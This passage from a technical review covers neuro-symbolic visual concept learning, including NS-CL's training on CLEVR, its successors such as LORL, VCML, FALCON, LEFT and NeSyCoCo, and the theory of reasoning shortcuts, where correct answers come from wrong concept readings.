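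Li and colleagues also criticised the curriculum because it treats all questions of the same depth as equally hard, relies on the designer's sense of what is difficult, and ignores what the model has already learned. Their alternative estimates each concept's difficulty and the model's current competence on it. The estimated chance of a correct answer is the product of σ(competence − difficulty) over the concepts in the question. Training uses only questions whose estimated chance lies between about 0.7% and 47%. This version converged after about 400,000 samples and reached 99.5% accuracy, but the result depends on the limits. When the team dropped every question with a chance below about 5% and kept all the easy ones, accuracy had reached only 70% after 770,000 samples.

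In CLEVR every `Relate` is followed by a `Filter`, as in "the cube left of the sphere", and Mao and colleagues found that this made relations harder to learn. This is probably because the answer then depends almost entirely on the "left of" scores of the cubes. For the second stage, they also added their own template, `Count(Relate(…, Filter(…, Scene)))`, which produces questions such as "What's the number of objects that are left of the cube?" The answer to this depends on the "left of" score of every object in the scene.

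### Searching for programs that give the right answer

By the third stage, perception is good enough to hold fixed, so NS-CL can enumerate programs instead of sampling them. It runs every valid program for a question on the scene and keeps those that give the right answer. This search is feasible because the types rule out most combinations and programs can only use concepts that the question mentions. The search assumes the current concept classifications are correct, so a misclassified object can cause it to discard the correct program.

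The set usually contains other programs besides the correct one. Some are harmless because they mean the same thing. For example, to determine whether a cube and a sphere share a colour, a program can compare the two directly with `AEQuery`, or collect everything with the cube's colour and check whether that includes a sphere.

Others are *spurious*: they are wrong, but happen to give the right answer in this scene. Mao and colleagues give this pair:

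`Filter(red, Relate(left, Filter(sphere, Scene)))`

`Filter(red, Relate(left, Filter(cube, Scene)))`

If a red object is left of both the sphere and the cube, the two programs return the same object. Both would be candidates for a question that mentions both shapes, such as "Is the red thing left of the sphere the same size as the cube?"

One option is to treat every program in the set as correct and make them all more probable. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, would then be the sum of −log Pr[*P*] over the set. To see what goes wrong, suppose there are just two candidates. The correct program always gives the right answer and has probability *c*. The spurious one gives the right answer in 80% of scenes and has probability 1 − *c*. The average loss is:

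`−log c − 0.8 · log(1 − c)`

This is smallest when *c* is 1/1.8, or 0.56. However many scenes the model is trained on, it will still assign the spurious program a probability of 44%.

Mao and colleagues instead multiply each term by the program's own current probability, which they treat as a constant when calculating the slope:

`loss = Σ_P Pr[P] · (−log Pr[P])`

By the same identity as before, following this slope maximises the total probability of the programs that give the right answer. It is what REINFORCE does on average, but calculated over every program instead of a sample. In the example, the average of that total is:

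`c + 0.8 · (1 − c) = 0.8 + 0.2c`

This is largest when *c* is 1. A scene in which both programs succeed favours neither. Each scene in which only the correct program succeeds moves probability towards it, and no scene moves probability away from it.

The argument works because the parser isn't given the image. It can't pick the sphere in one scene and the cube in another to get the right answer, so a spurious program has to give the right answer in every scene that comes with the same question. Replacing concept words with placeholders also helps, because "left of the sphere" and "left of the cylinder" become the same input, and a wrong program then has to work for every question of that form.

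A serious objection to this weighting, however, is that it favours programs that are already probable. In the example, the pull towards the correct program is proportional to *c*(1 − *c*), so it is about 25 times weaker when *c* is 0.01 than when *c* is 0.5. Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *From Language to Programs*, using instructions such as one to move a man in a yellow hat to the left of a woman in blue. On average, at least 1,600 programs per example produced the right final arrangement, and nearly all of them were spurious. Weighting programs by their probability gave accuracies between 0.0% and 0.9%. Weighting all the successful programs equally, which is close to the option that Mao and colleagues rejected, gave accuracies between 23.5% and 63.6%.

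The two results are compatible. Guu and colleagues started from an untrained parser, which gave every successful program a low probability and therefore almost no weight. NS-CL begins its search after two stages of easier questions, when the correct program should already have a reasonable probability. It also sees about 100,000 questions from a small number of templates, and Guu and colleagues note that spurious programs tend to cancel out across examples while correct ones reinforce each other. The method worked on CLEVR, where the parser's accuracy exceeded 99.9%. This result is weaker evidence for ordinary language, where the same structure may occur only a few times.

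Training on more scenes also cannot correct an error that never changes an answer. When such errors are systematic, they are called *reasoning shortcuts*. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) gives a simple CLEVR example in which a model misjudged an object's size but still answered correctly because the program did not use that object.

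### Results on ordinary CLEVR

Mao and colleagues trained NS-CL on 5,000 images with 20 generated questions each. It answered 98.9% of CLEVR's validation questions correctly and classified objects' colours, shapes, sizes and materials with about 99% accuracy, although the training data had no labels for these properties. Accuracy on spatial relations was lower, which they attribute to CLEVR having no questions that directly test a relation.

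FiLM and MAC don't classify individual objects, so Mao and colleagues needed an indirect test to compare how well different models had learned concepts. They asked questions such as "How many red objects are there?" for every concept. NS-CL scored 98.7%, MAC 95.9% and IEP 90.6%. These questions also test counting, which is built into NS-CL.

The difference between the models is much larger when training data is scarce. The first two columns below come from the original NS-CL experiments, and the third from a later comparison that Mao, Shi and colleagues made on a simplified subset of CLEVR:

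| Model | All training images | 10% of the images | 10% of the data, later comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| NS-CL | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| NS-VQA | not included | not included | 98.6% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 67.3% | 85.4% |
| TbD | 99.1% | 54.2% | 44.5% |

NS-CL loses almost no accuracy when trained on a tenth of the images. Mao and colleagues suggest this is because it only has to learn what the concepts look like and how to translate questions into programs, whereas MAC and TbD must also learn to carry out steps such as counting. This explanation seems right, though incomplete, and NS-VQA, which has the same kind of executor, does equally well.

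But the size of the lead over MAC is uncertain. It is about 32 percentage points in the original experiment and 13 in the later one. Looking back in 2025, Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu give NS-CL's lead over all the baselines as 14%. Hudson and Manning had also measured MAC at 85.5% on a tenth of the data, while the other models they tried scored between 49.0% and 54.9%.

One possible reason for the discrepancy is how the tenth was chosen. Hudson and Manning drew 70,000 questions at random. Since each image has about ten questions, their sample would cover roughly 65% of the images, or about 45,000, whereas a tenth of the images is only 7,000. MAC may therefore be limited more by the variety of images than by the number of questions, in which case the 32-point gap would be partly due to perception.

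The models compared also had different help. NS-CL had a trained object detector and a curriculum of questions sorted by difficulty. Object features alone were not enough for MAC or TbD to match it, but Mao and colleagues report no run in which either model followed the curriculum. The results are therefore good evidence that the full NS-CL method needs little data, but they don't show how much of the reduction comes from separating perception from reasoning.

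The model also had help from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which ResNet-34 had already trained. Mao and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-34 starting from random weights. Accuracy on shape fell from 98.7% to 97.5%, the other attributes hardly changed, and accuracy on questions fell from 98.9% to 98.2%. (The main text of the paper gives the last drop as 0.5 points instead of 0.7.) ImageNet contributed little, so the concepts come mostly from CLEVR.

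### What NS-CL did not have to learn

Mao and colleagues write that the model learns "by simply looking at images and reading paired questions and answers". They supplied a good deal more than that:

| Supplied | What it saves the model from learning |
|---|---|
| The DSL and its executor | How to count, compare, combine sets and follow a relation |
| A list of concept words and their types | That "red" describes an object, "left" relates two objects and "shape" names an attribute |
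| Rules for grouping concept words | That "red matte object" is a single description |
| A detector trained on 4,000 images with boxes | Where one object ends and another begins |
| ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet | General visual features, mostly useful for shape |
| The order of questions and scenes | Which examples to learn from first |
| An extra question template | How to isolate the effect of a relation |

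The boxes are labels on images, even though they don't specify what the objects are. The paper leaves out the boxes when it describes ImageNet as the only extra supervision for perception.

The curriculum also contains hidden labels. It sorts questions by program depth and scenes by number of objects, using information from CLEVR's generator. NS-CL never trains on correct programs as targets, so "no program annotations" is true of its loss, but information from the programs still determines which examples the model sees and when. Sentence length can roughly substitute for program depth, and Mao, Shi and colleagues used it in their later model. Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu describe designing curricula automatically as an unsolved problem.

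Writing the word list for CLEVR takes a few minutes because the dataset has only 15 concepts for objects and four for relations. Li and colleagues note that one widely used collection of photographs involves more than 2,000 visual concepts, some of which overlap, like "huge" and "large", and some of which are subjective, like "busy". A designer would find it much harder to list and sort these in advance. Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu accept the reliance on a predefined DSL and set of concepts as a drawback of the approach. Later work removes some of the supplied parts. In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026), the perception module learns the properties of objects from as little as 1% of the concept labels.

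NS-CL therefore learns two substantial things from images and answers: what each concept looks like, and which program each form of question stands for. It does not learn end to end, if that means one error signal shapes the whole system, because the answers never adjust the detector and the executor has no parameters to adjust. Its designers also specified that "red" is a word for how an object looks, leaving NS-CL to learn which appearance goes with the word.

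## Later models that learn more of what NS-CL was given

NS-CL was given an object detector, a list of concept words sorted by type, and a DSL. Later models learn or replace each of these. Every replacement requires something new, most often a pretrained parser or language model, and only some have made the system better at handling new combinations.

### Finding the objects

NS-CL's detector learned from boxes around the objects in 4,000 images. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Language-Mediated, Object-Centric Representation Learning*, did without the boxes. Their model, LORL, can build on Slot Attention, a network that divides an image among a fixed number of slots. For each slot *k* the network produces a picture *x*ₖ and a mask *m*ₖ that shows where the picture belongs. Training reduces the difference between the original image *I* and the sum of the masked pictures:

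`loss = ‖ Σ_k m_k · x_k − I ‖²`

Nothing in this loss defines an object. Three slots that each hold part of a coffee maker can reproduce the image as well as one slot that holds all of it. LORL therefore also uses the answers to questions. It gives each slot an "objectness" score *s*ₖ between 0 and 1, for whether the slot holds a single object, and adds this score to `Filter`:

`Filter: out_k = min(in_k, s_k, Pr[slot k has the concept])`

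If the model puts a frying pan and its handle in separate slots, it may answer a question about the pan incorrectly. Training then passes the error back through the executor and adjusts the slots by gradient descent.

Wang and colleagues tested LORL on computer-generated images of household objects. Slot Attention alone split 15.7% of objects between several masks, while LORL split 10.0%. LORL answered 92.7% of questions correctly, compared with 97.9% for NS-CL with its detector and 78.3% for IEP, so doing without boxes lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. The concepts also transferred to a new task, finding the object that a phrase describes. LORL found 84.4% of the objects without training on such phrases, while a module network trained on 17,000 of them, with correct masks, found 90.1%.

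However, LORL's parser trained on questions paired with correct programs, which NS-CL did not need. LORL also needed plain backgrounds and large objects, because slot models of the time could not handle the original dataset's small, transparent objects and complex scenes. It needed many questions too, since with 22,500 instead of 90,000 it separated objects no better than Slot Attention did from images alone.

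*Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* also uses slots, but learns its concepts from a small number of labelled images instead of from answers. It reserves a separate part of each slot's vector for shape, colour, size and material. On CLEVR, its accuracy depended on how many of the 70,000 images had labels:

| Images with labels | Shape | Colour | Size | Material |
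|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.4% | 21.8% | 88.1% | 83.6% |
| 15% | 84.1% | 78.7% | 97.4% | 94.1% |
| 100% | 93.1% | 91.4% | 98.8% | 96.8% |

So 1% of the labels is enough to learn size and material roughly, since each has two values, but not colour, which has eight values and where guessing would score 12.5%. NS-CL reached about 99% on all four attributes without attribute labels, though it was given bounding boxes and 100,000 questions.

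The model passes its descriptions to a separate reasoner, such as Popper, a program that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. With 1% of the labels, Popper found the rule "contains a yellow sphere" but ran out of time on "a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere", which needed at least 25%. It failed to find "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube" with 25% of the labels but succeeded with 75%. A rule that combines several concepts needs all of them to be accurate, so weak perception most harms the combinations that separation should help with. Popper also scored zero on "exactly two metal objects" and "all spheres are blue", even with perfect descriptions, so better perception would not have helped.

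The learned concepts transferred unevenly to images of a different kind. After further training on a version of CLEVR with textured surfaces, the model recognised 91% of shapes but only 22% of colours. When the transfer went from textured to plain objects, accuracy was about 90% on every concept. The most favourable result was on photographs of skin lesions. With 1% of the labels, the model was 74.7% accurate on a second collection it had not trained on, compared with 69.5% for DINOv2, a large pretrained image model.

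This is doubtful evidence of generalisation. On the first collection, rules for "malignant" that relied on the same model's descriptions scored at most 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that rarely detects malignancy can still look accurate if most of the lesions are benign. With 15% or more of the labels, DINOv2 was ahead.

### Learning a new word from a few examples

Someone who sees one red cube and hears the word "red" can't tell whether it refers to the colour or the shape. It helps to know that "red" and "green" describe the same property. *Visual Concept-Metaconcept Learning* (Han, Mao and colleagues, 2020) introduces VCML, a model that learns such relations between concepts from questions without images, such as "Do red and green describe the same property of objects?"

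VCML places all objects and concepts in one space, where NS-CL has a separate space for each attribute. Each vector **x** marks off a region, which consists of all points **y** with (**y** − **x**)·**x** > 0. This is everything beyond a flat boundary that passes through **x** at right angles to it. The size of a region is its share of a normal distribution centred on the origin, so a longer vector marks off a smaller region. The model classifies an object by how much of its region lies inside the concept's region:

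`Pr[object is red] = size(object ∩ red) / size(object)`

The same calculation compares two concepts. If "cube" and "block" are synonyms, each region should lie almost entirely inside the other. If a tern is a kind of bird, the region for "tern" should lie inside the region for "bird", but not the reverse. For each relation, a small network learns to recognise the corresponding pattern of overlaps.

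*Visual Concept-Metaconcept Learning* compares VCML with MAC and with a version of NS-CL that can also answer questions about relations between concepts. Guessing would score 50% on each test:

| Test | MAC | NS-CL | VCML |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR words known only as synonyms | 68.7% | 80.2% | 94.1% |
| Cubes in new colours, 200 training images | 94.2% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Cubes in new colours, 20 training images | 79.7% | 95.7% | 95.1% |
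| Kinds of bird with five training images each | 70.8% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| Words in photographs known only as synonyms | 49.5% | 49.3% | 50.5% |

The tests on cubes bear most directly on systematic generalisation. Nearly all the cubes in training had one of a few colours, and the models then had to answer questions about cubes in other colours. With only 20 images of the new combinations, both concept-based models scored about 15 points higher than MAC. VCML did no better than NS-CL, so the advantage comes from something the two share. That could be the fixed executor, the concept vectors, or the pretrained object detector and parser. Han and colleagues did not test these separately.

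On the bird data, the questions about relations between concepts helped MAC, the purely neural model, most. Without them, its score fell from 70.8% to 60.4%, while VCML's fell from 80.2% to 78.5%. On photographs, no model learned the new words.

*FALCON* (Mei, Mao and colleagues, 2022) goes further by learning a word from a single image. If the accompanying sentence is "The object left of the yellow cube is red", FALCON turns it into a program and runs it with the concepts it already has to find the object that "red" describes. A second sentence, such as "Red is a kind of colour", relates the new concept to known ones.

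In FALCON, a concept is a box in a high-dimensional space, and an object is nearly a point. An object is red if its point lies inside the box for "red", and one concept is a kind of another if its box lies inside the other's. To learn a word, a network starts from several random boxes, adjusts each one to fit the known relations and then the example, and keeps the box that makes the example most probable. The network learned to do this from other concepts, so a new word requires no further training.

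The value of the second sentence depended heavily on the form in which a model received it. These are the results on CLEVR:

| Model | Form of the second sentence | Image and first sentence only | With second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | Text | 61.8% | 62.1% |
| NS-CL with a text network | Text | 56.8% | 61.4% |
| NS-CL with a graph network | Graph of relations | 65.0% | 84.1% |
| FALCON | Graph of relations | 68.5% | 88.4% |

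FALCON and the two versions of NS-CL all use the same fixed executor. The NS-CL version that processed the sentence as text gained less than five points, while the models that received it as explicit relations gained 19 or 20. Most of the benefit therefore comes from turning the sentence into relations, which a pretrained parser did, and comparatively little comes from how the model executes programs.

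FALCON also depends on the concepts it already has. When Mei and colleagues halved the number of bird species used for practice, accuracy on new kinds of bird fell from 81.3% to 76.3%. On questions about photographs of ordinary scenes, where guessing would get about half right, FALCON scored 56.0%, barely ahead of MAC's 55.0%.

### Replacing the operations and the word list

VCML and FALCON can add words, but they still rely on a DSL that people wrote. One alternative is grammar-based lexicon learning, which derives a concept from each word's grammatical role. Hsu, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *What's Left?*, instead had a language model, GPT-3.5, translate each question into first-order logic. In the notation of their model, LEFT, the report's opening question would be roughly:

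`describe(iota(c, colour(c, iota(x, cube(x) and right(x, iota(y, red(y) and matte(y)))))))`

Here `iota(x, …)` means "the *x* such that". LEFT uses the same general operations, such as "and", "not", "exists" and "count", for images, 3D scenes, human movements and robots. When the language model uses a new word such as `cube` or `right`, LEFT creates a small neural network that learns the word's meaning from the training data, so these words don't have to be listed in advance.

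This language can express more than NS-CL's. It has "not", which NS-CL lacks, and it can describe the third object from the left as the one with exactly two objects to its left: `iota(x, eq(count(y, left(y, x)), 2))`. However, Hsu and colleagues describe `eq` as comparing two single numbers, so running this query would require a version of `eq` that makes the comparison for each object.

The language model brings its own errors. Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *NeSyCoCo*, report LEFT's accuracy on three tasks built from CLEVR scenes, with correct programs and with programs from a language model:

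| Task | Correct programs | Programs from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a described object | 100% | 94% |
| Multi-step puzzles | 92% | 75% |
| Completing abstract patterns | 100% | 87% |

LEFT was not trained on any of these tasks. When given correct programs, its concepts and executor transferred almost perfectly, so most of its errors came from translating language into programs. VisProg and ViperGPT, which use a language model to write programs that call pretrained vision models, scored no more than 51% on any of the three tasks.

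Because LEFT has a separate network for each word, the networks for "large" and "huge" share nothing, and a word that never occurred in training has no trained network. NeSyCoCo, which builds on LEFT, uses one network for all words. Its input is the object's features and a word embedding, a vector that reflects how people use the word in text. Since "huge" and "large" have similar embeddings, the network should give them similar scores.

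To test this, Kamali and colleagues built CLEVR-SYN, which replaces words in CLEVR's programs with similar ones that the model has not trained on:

| Version | Words replaced in each program | LEFT | NeSyCoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One | 81.9% | 92.1% |
| Medium | Up to three | 64.8% | 81.2% |
| Hard | All those on a list of 15 | 49.5% | 73.4% |

The improvement is large, but it depends on the words. Across objects, the scores for "huge" and "large" had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was only −0.02 for "ball" and "sphere" and 0.06 for "box" and "cube", so the model effectively failed to treat the new words as synonyms. Accuracy also depends on the embeddings, and it fell to 80.7% on the easy version, slightly below LEFT's, with embeddings from a different language tool, spaCy. NeSyCoCo therefore no longer needs a list of concepts, but it depends on how well word use in text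 matches what things look like.

### Multiplying scores instead of taking the minimum

NeSyCoCo also changes how the executor combines concepts. For "and", LEFT takes the minimum of two scores, as NS-CL does, while NeSyCoCo multiplies them.

Combining two concept scores *a* and *b* by their product instead of their minimum lets one training example correct both scores. The product's slope is *b* with respect to *a* and *a* with respect to *b*, whereas the minimum has a nonzero slope only for the smaller score. Suppose an object that should count as a red cube scores 0.6 for cube and 0.7 for red. With the minimum, the slopes are 1 for cube and 0 for red, so the model learns only about cubes. With the product, they are 0.7 and 0.6, so it learns about both concepts.

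The product works less well when every score is low. If the same object scores 0.05 for "cube" and 0.02 for "red", the product's slope is 0.02 with respect to the "cube" score and 0.05 with respect to the "red" score, so the model learns almost nothing from the error. The minimum would still pass the full correction to "red".

The other effect is on the answers. Suppose two objects both score 0.6 for cube, but one scores 0.6 for red and the other 0.99. The minimum is 0.6 for both, so they tie as matches for "red cube". The products are 0.36 and 0.59, so multiplying the scores ranks the second object higher.

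Kamali and colleagues give a further reason for the change. LEFT combines raw scores that have no fixed range, and they found that the range varies considerably between concepts. They argue that LEFT often undervalues "red" when combining it with "rubber" as a result. NeSyCoCo therefore first applies a sigmoid, which puts every score between 0 and 1 and makes it possible to multiply them. The sigmoid alone would not change the result of "and", because it keeps the scores in the same order and the minimum would still pick the same concept.

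NeSyCoCo also replaces the softmax that converts a set into a single object. It rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

`iota: out_i = (in_i − min) / (max − min)`

If two objects fit equally well, both now score 1, where a softmax would split the weight between them. But the highest score always becomes 1, even if nothing fits. In the earlier example where perception mistook the blue cube for a cylinder, the scores after `Filter(cube)` were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05. This formula turns them into 0, 0.67 and 1, so the green cylinder counts as a perfect match for a cube when the executor should have reported that it found none.

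### Does NeSyCoCo handle new combinations better?

On CoGenT, the version of CLEVR with swapped colours, the gain is small. Kamali and colleagues compare NeSyCoCo with LEFT and with MDETR, a purely neural model:

| Model | Colours as in training | Colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| MDETR | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| LEFT | 99.5% | 76.2% |
| NeSyCoCo | 99.6% | 78.8% |

All three models lose more than 20 points, although the paper presents the result as evidence of strong generalisation. LEFT, which completely separates perception from reasoning, does exactly as well as a model that doesn't separate them at all. One would expect this if the errors come from perception, since the executor cannot correct them.

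The advantage is much clearer on ReaSCAN, a set of commands about objects on a two-dimensional grid. Each test uses a combination that is missing from training, and the model has to find the object that the command refers to. GroCoT and the Syntax-Guided Transformer are both purely neural:

| Missing from training | GroCoT | Syntax-Guided Transformer | LEFT | NeSyCoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yellow square" | 99.4% | 99.6% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
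| Any mention of red squares | 85.7% | 97.3% | 80.3% | 94.1% |
| "Small cylinder" | 95.4% | 99.6% | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| Small red circle with large blue square | 90.4% | 95.4% | 93.0% | 98.9% |
| "Same size as" with "inside of" | 83.5% | 90.1% | 95.8% | 98.7% |
| Three relative clauses | 70.2% | 92.5% | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Two relative clauses joined by "that is" | 27.7% | 21.7% | 91.5% | 95.9% |
| Average | 78.5% | 85.2% | 92.3% | 97.5% |

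Most of the gap comes from the clauses joined by "that is", on which both purely neural models do very badly. Without that test, the Syntax-Guided Transformer averages 95.8%, between LEFT's 92.4% and NeSyCoCo's 97.7%. LEFT and NeSyCoCo get their programs from large language models, which must have been trained on many such clauses in ordinary text. Their success on this test could therefore come from language pretraining as much as from separating perception from reasoning.

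Kamali and colleagues also removed NeSyCoCo's changes one at a time. Returning to LEFT's way of combining scores lowered the average by 4.0 points, whereas removing the word embeddings lowered it by 1.0. The details of execution evidently matter, even between two systems that separate perception and reasoning in the same way. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 4.0-point drop is due to multiplication, because the sigmoid and the new `iota` changed too.

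### Videos, robots and rules

Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu describe how researchers have extended the approach beyond still images. For videos, one system combines concepts with a learned model of how objects move, and can predict what would happen if, for example, someone removed a red block. For 3D scenes, another adds relations among three objects, which it needs to interpret phrases such as "facing the chair, the lamp on its right". In robotics, an action such as "put left of" has a condition that must hold beforehand (the robot is holding the object), a result (the object is left of the other one) and a learned controller that produces the movement. One robot system reuses concepts from images and learns only the movements.

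The overview's main claim is that such concepts generalise across tasks and domains, but the only accuracy it states is NS-CL's 98.9% with a tenth of the CLEVR data. It describes the other results in words. The overview also acknowledges that researchers have built these systems in isolation, with little shared knowledge, so "left" in one system usually has no connection with "left" in another.

Some work from 2026 aims to learn the rules as well as the concepts. In *Think-Verify-Revise* (Afshari, Basci and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model proposes logical rules, a differentiable logic network tests them on images, and the vision-language model uses the failures to revise them. From three examples, the system found valid rules for Sudoku puzzles made of pictures. The robot system in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026) learns eight concepts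 from labels that show only whether a scene is safe, much as NS-CL learns from answers, but people still write its safety rules.

Other robot systems invent their own concepts, and *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) describes problems with two of them. In IVNTR, the concepts are neural networks that are hard to interpret. VisualPredicator writes its concepts as readable Python programs, but these query a vision-language model, which can be unreliable when a single query involves complex logic.

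In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models turn a written description into logical constraints on a neural network's output. The best models could do it, but their success depended on how detailed the description was. If a system enforces the constraints strictly, a rule that wrongly excludes a correct answer makes that answer impossible to predict. Bortolotti and colleagues still supplied the concepts, giving the language models a complete list of variables with their meanings, because identifying the right symbols is itself a hard problem.

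## What theory says separation can and cannot guarantee

NS-CL and its successors learn different parts of the system, but most of them compute an answer in the same way:

`Answer = Execute(Parse(question), Perceive(image))`

A short argument from this structure shows what fixed operations are worth. Call each classification that the program uses a *reading*, for example that object 3 is red. Suppose the executor is correct, so that the right program and the right readings always produce the right answer. A wrong answer then requires a wrong program or at least one wrong reading, and therefore:

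`Pr[wrong answer] ≤ Pr[wrong program] + Pr[at least one needed reading is wrong]`

This holds for any mix of questions and images, however different from the training data, and for programs the system has never run. A neural module network would need a third term for modules that carry out their step incorrectly, and that term can grow when familiar modules are combined in new ways. The term is zero when fixed code carries out the steps.

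The argument holds only if the DSL can express the question and a missed object counts as a wrong reading. Execution must also be discrete, because soft scores can distort counts.

A bigger limitation is that both terms on the right refer to the new data. Training makes them small for examples like those in the training set, but the argument does not guarantee that they stay small elsewhere. Placeholders protect NS-CL's parser against new concept words but not against new sentence structures, and the perception network has no protection against unfamiliar combinations of colour and shape. The inequality also does not show that a purely neural model does worse, because that model's total error could be smaller even though it has no separate terms to add up.

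### How small errors add up

A single question can depend on many readings. "How many red cubes are there?", asked about a scene with ten objects, uses the colour and the shape of each one, which makes 20. If each reading is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all 20 are right with a probability of 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Other accuracies give:

| Accuracy of each reading | Chance that all 20 are right |
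|---|---|
| 99.95% | 99% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 90% | 12% |

Without independence, the chance of at least one error is still at most 20 × 1%, or 20%.

NS-CL does much better than this on ordinary CLEVR, where its readings and its answers are both about 99% accurate. Many questions need fewer than 20 readings, and many wrong readings are harmless, since mistaking a blue sphere for a green one doesn't change the number of red cubes. Errors probably also cluster on a few objects that are hard to see. Still, the table shows how slightly less accurate perception could lead to far less accurate answers, even if the executor works perfectly.

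### Right answers from wrong concepts

The inequality requires correct concept readings, but NS-CL trains on answers, and a system can answer every training question correctly while misreading the images. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) formally defines such a reasoning shortcut as concept readings that fit the training answers as well as any readings could but do not match the true concepts.

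To make this precise, let *g* be the true concepts in an image, let α(*g*) be what the system reads, and let β be the fixed reasoning that turns concepts into an answer. If readings are all-or-nothing, α is a reasoning shortcut when it differs from the correct map, α(*g*) = *g*, and yet:

`β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data`

One can therefore count the shortcuts by counting all the maps that satisfy this condition and subtracting 1 for the correct map.

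Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the subject, give a small example. A network reads handwritten digits one at a time, and fixed code adds them. There are only two training examples: a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. The network could learn these readings:

| Digit in the image | Shortcut reading |
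|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 |

Both training answers are correct, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. But if the system is then asked to add a 2 and a 4, it computes 4 + 3 and answers 7. It fails on this new combination even though both digits are familiar and its addition is correct.

This is one of many shortcuts. The readings for 4 and 5 can be any two digits that add up to 9, which gives ten possibilities, and the readings for 3 and 2 can be any two that add up to 5, which gives six. That makes 60 maps, of which 59 are shortcuts. More pictures of the same two pairs would not rule out any of them.

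### What determines the number of shortcuts

Adding two pairs to the training data rules out every map except the correct one. Suppose the new pairs are two 5s with the answer 10, and a 5 and a 3 with the answer 8. The model must read 5 correctly to get 10. That fixes 4 through the sum of 9 and 3 through the sum of 8, and 3 then fixes 2.

For some rules, however, shortcuts remain even when every situation occurs in training. Suppose a self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Three situations lead to "stop": a pedestrian, a red light, or both. The system can read each of these as any of the three and still make the right decision, so 3³ = 27 maps fit the data, and 26 of them are shortcuts. In general, *M* situations with the same answer multiply the number of maps that fit by *M* to the power *M*.

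Such a shortcut does no harm until the rule changes. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the same perception network in an ambulance, which is allowed to cross a red light in an emergency. If the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance drives on when there are people in the road.

The design of the perception network also affects how many shortcuts exist. Suppose the task is to decide whether two binary digits differ. A network that reads both digits together can map each of the four possible pairs to either of the two pairs with the same answer, so 2⁴ = 16 maps fit the answers and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the same network reads each digit separately, the only shortcut is to swap 0 and 1 everywhere. NS-CL benefits similarly from describing objects one at a time, although each description includes features of the whole image.

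In larger problems, counting by hand is hopeless. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that deciding whether a set of rules excludes every shortcut is coNP-complete, and that counting the shortcuts is #P-complete. No known method does either in polynomial time for every set of rules. They do give a procedure that settles the question for particular cases. In one of their examples, four images stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the rules fix the sums of two pairs. Eight one-to-one maps fit, and labelling one image leaves two. (The paper gives four, which is correct only if two images may have the same value.)

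For NS-CL, the rules are the programs of all its training questions. If every question asked whether two objects had the same colour, a system that compared colour names could permute the eight names in any of 40,320 ways and still answer every question correctly. Questions such as "What colour is the cube?" rule out all but the correct naming, because the answer names the colour. CLEVR has many questions of this kind, which probably explains why NS-CL learned its concepts almost perfectly without labels for them.

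### Remedies and their costs

Most remedies add information about the concepts or restrict what the network can learn:

| Remedy | What it costs | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | Annotation, in the worst case for every combination | Errors on combinations without labels |
| Train on several tasks that share concepts | Answers for each task | Maps that happen to fit all the tasks |
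| Label a few typical examples of each concept | A small amount of annotation | Errors where the concepts don't form clear clusters |
| Add rules | An expert, and rules that can be changed | Maps that fit the new rules |
| Require the concepts to suffice for redrawing the image | A second network, and simple enough images | Swaps, which lose no information |
| Process each object separately | A way to find the objects | Consistent misreadings of single objects |
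| Spread predictions evenly over the concepts | Almost nothing | Potentially any shortcut, since there is no guarantee |

The choice of tasks strongly affects how many maps remain. The original two examples of addition leave 60. If the system must also judge whether the first digit is greater than the second, 15 remain. If it must give the product instead, four remain. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* states that sum and product together leave only the correct map, but exchanging 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sums nor the products in these examples. All three tasks together do leave only the correct map.

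Marconato and colleagues conclude in the overview that no remedy is best in every case. Extra labels and tasks work well but take a lot of resources, while methods that need fewer resources are less reliable. When shortcuts can't be removed, it helps to know which concepts they affect. One method, BEARS, trains perception networks to solve the same task with different readings, and 5 to 10 networks are enough in practice. If the networks give the same readings for green lights but different ones for pedestrians, users know to distrust the pedestrian readings.

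### When the program is learned too

The discussion so far has assumed that the reasoning is fixed and correct. In NS-CL the operations are fixed, but the parser has to learn which program each question stands for, and a wrong program can compensate for a wrong concept. For the question "Is there a red object left of the cube?", the parser might reverse the roles and look for a cube "left of" the red object, while perception learns "left of" as right of. In a scene with one red object and one cube, these two errors cancel and the answer is always correct. Questions such as "How many objects are left of the cube?" would expose the error, and NS-CL's training includes an extra template for such questions.

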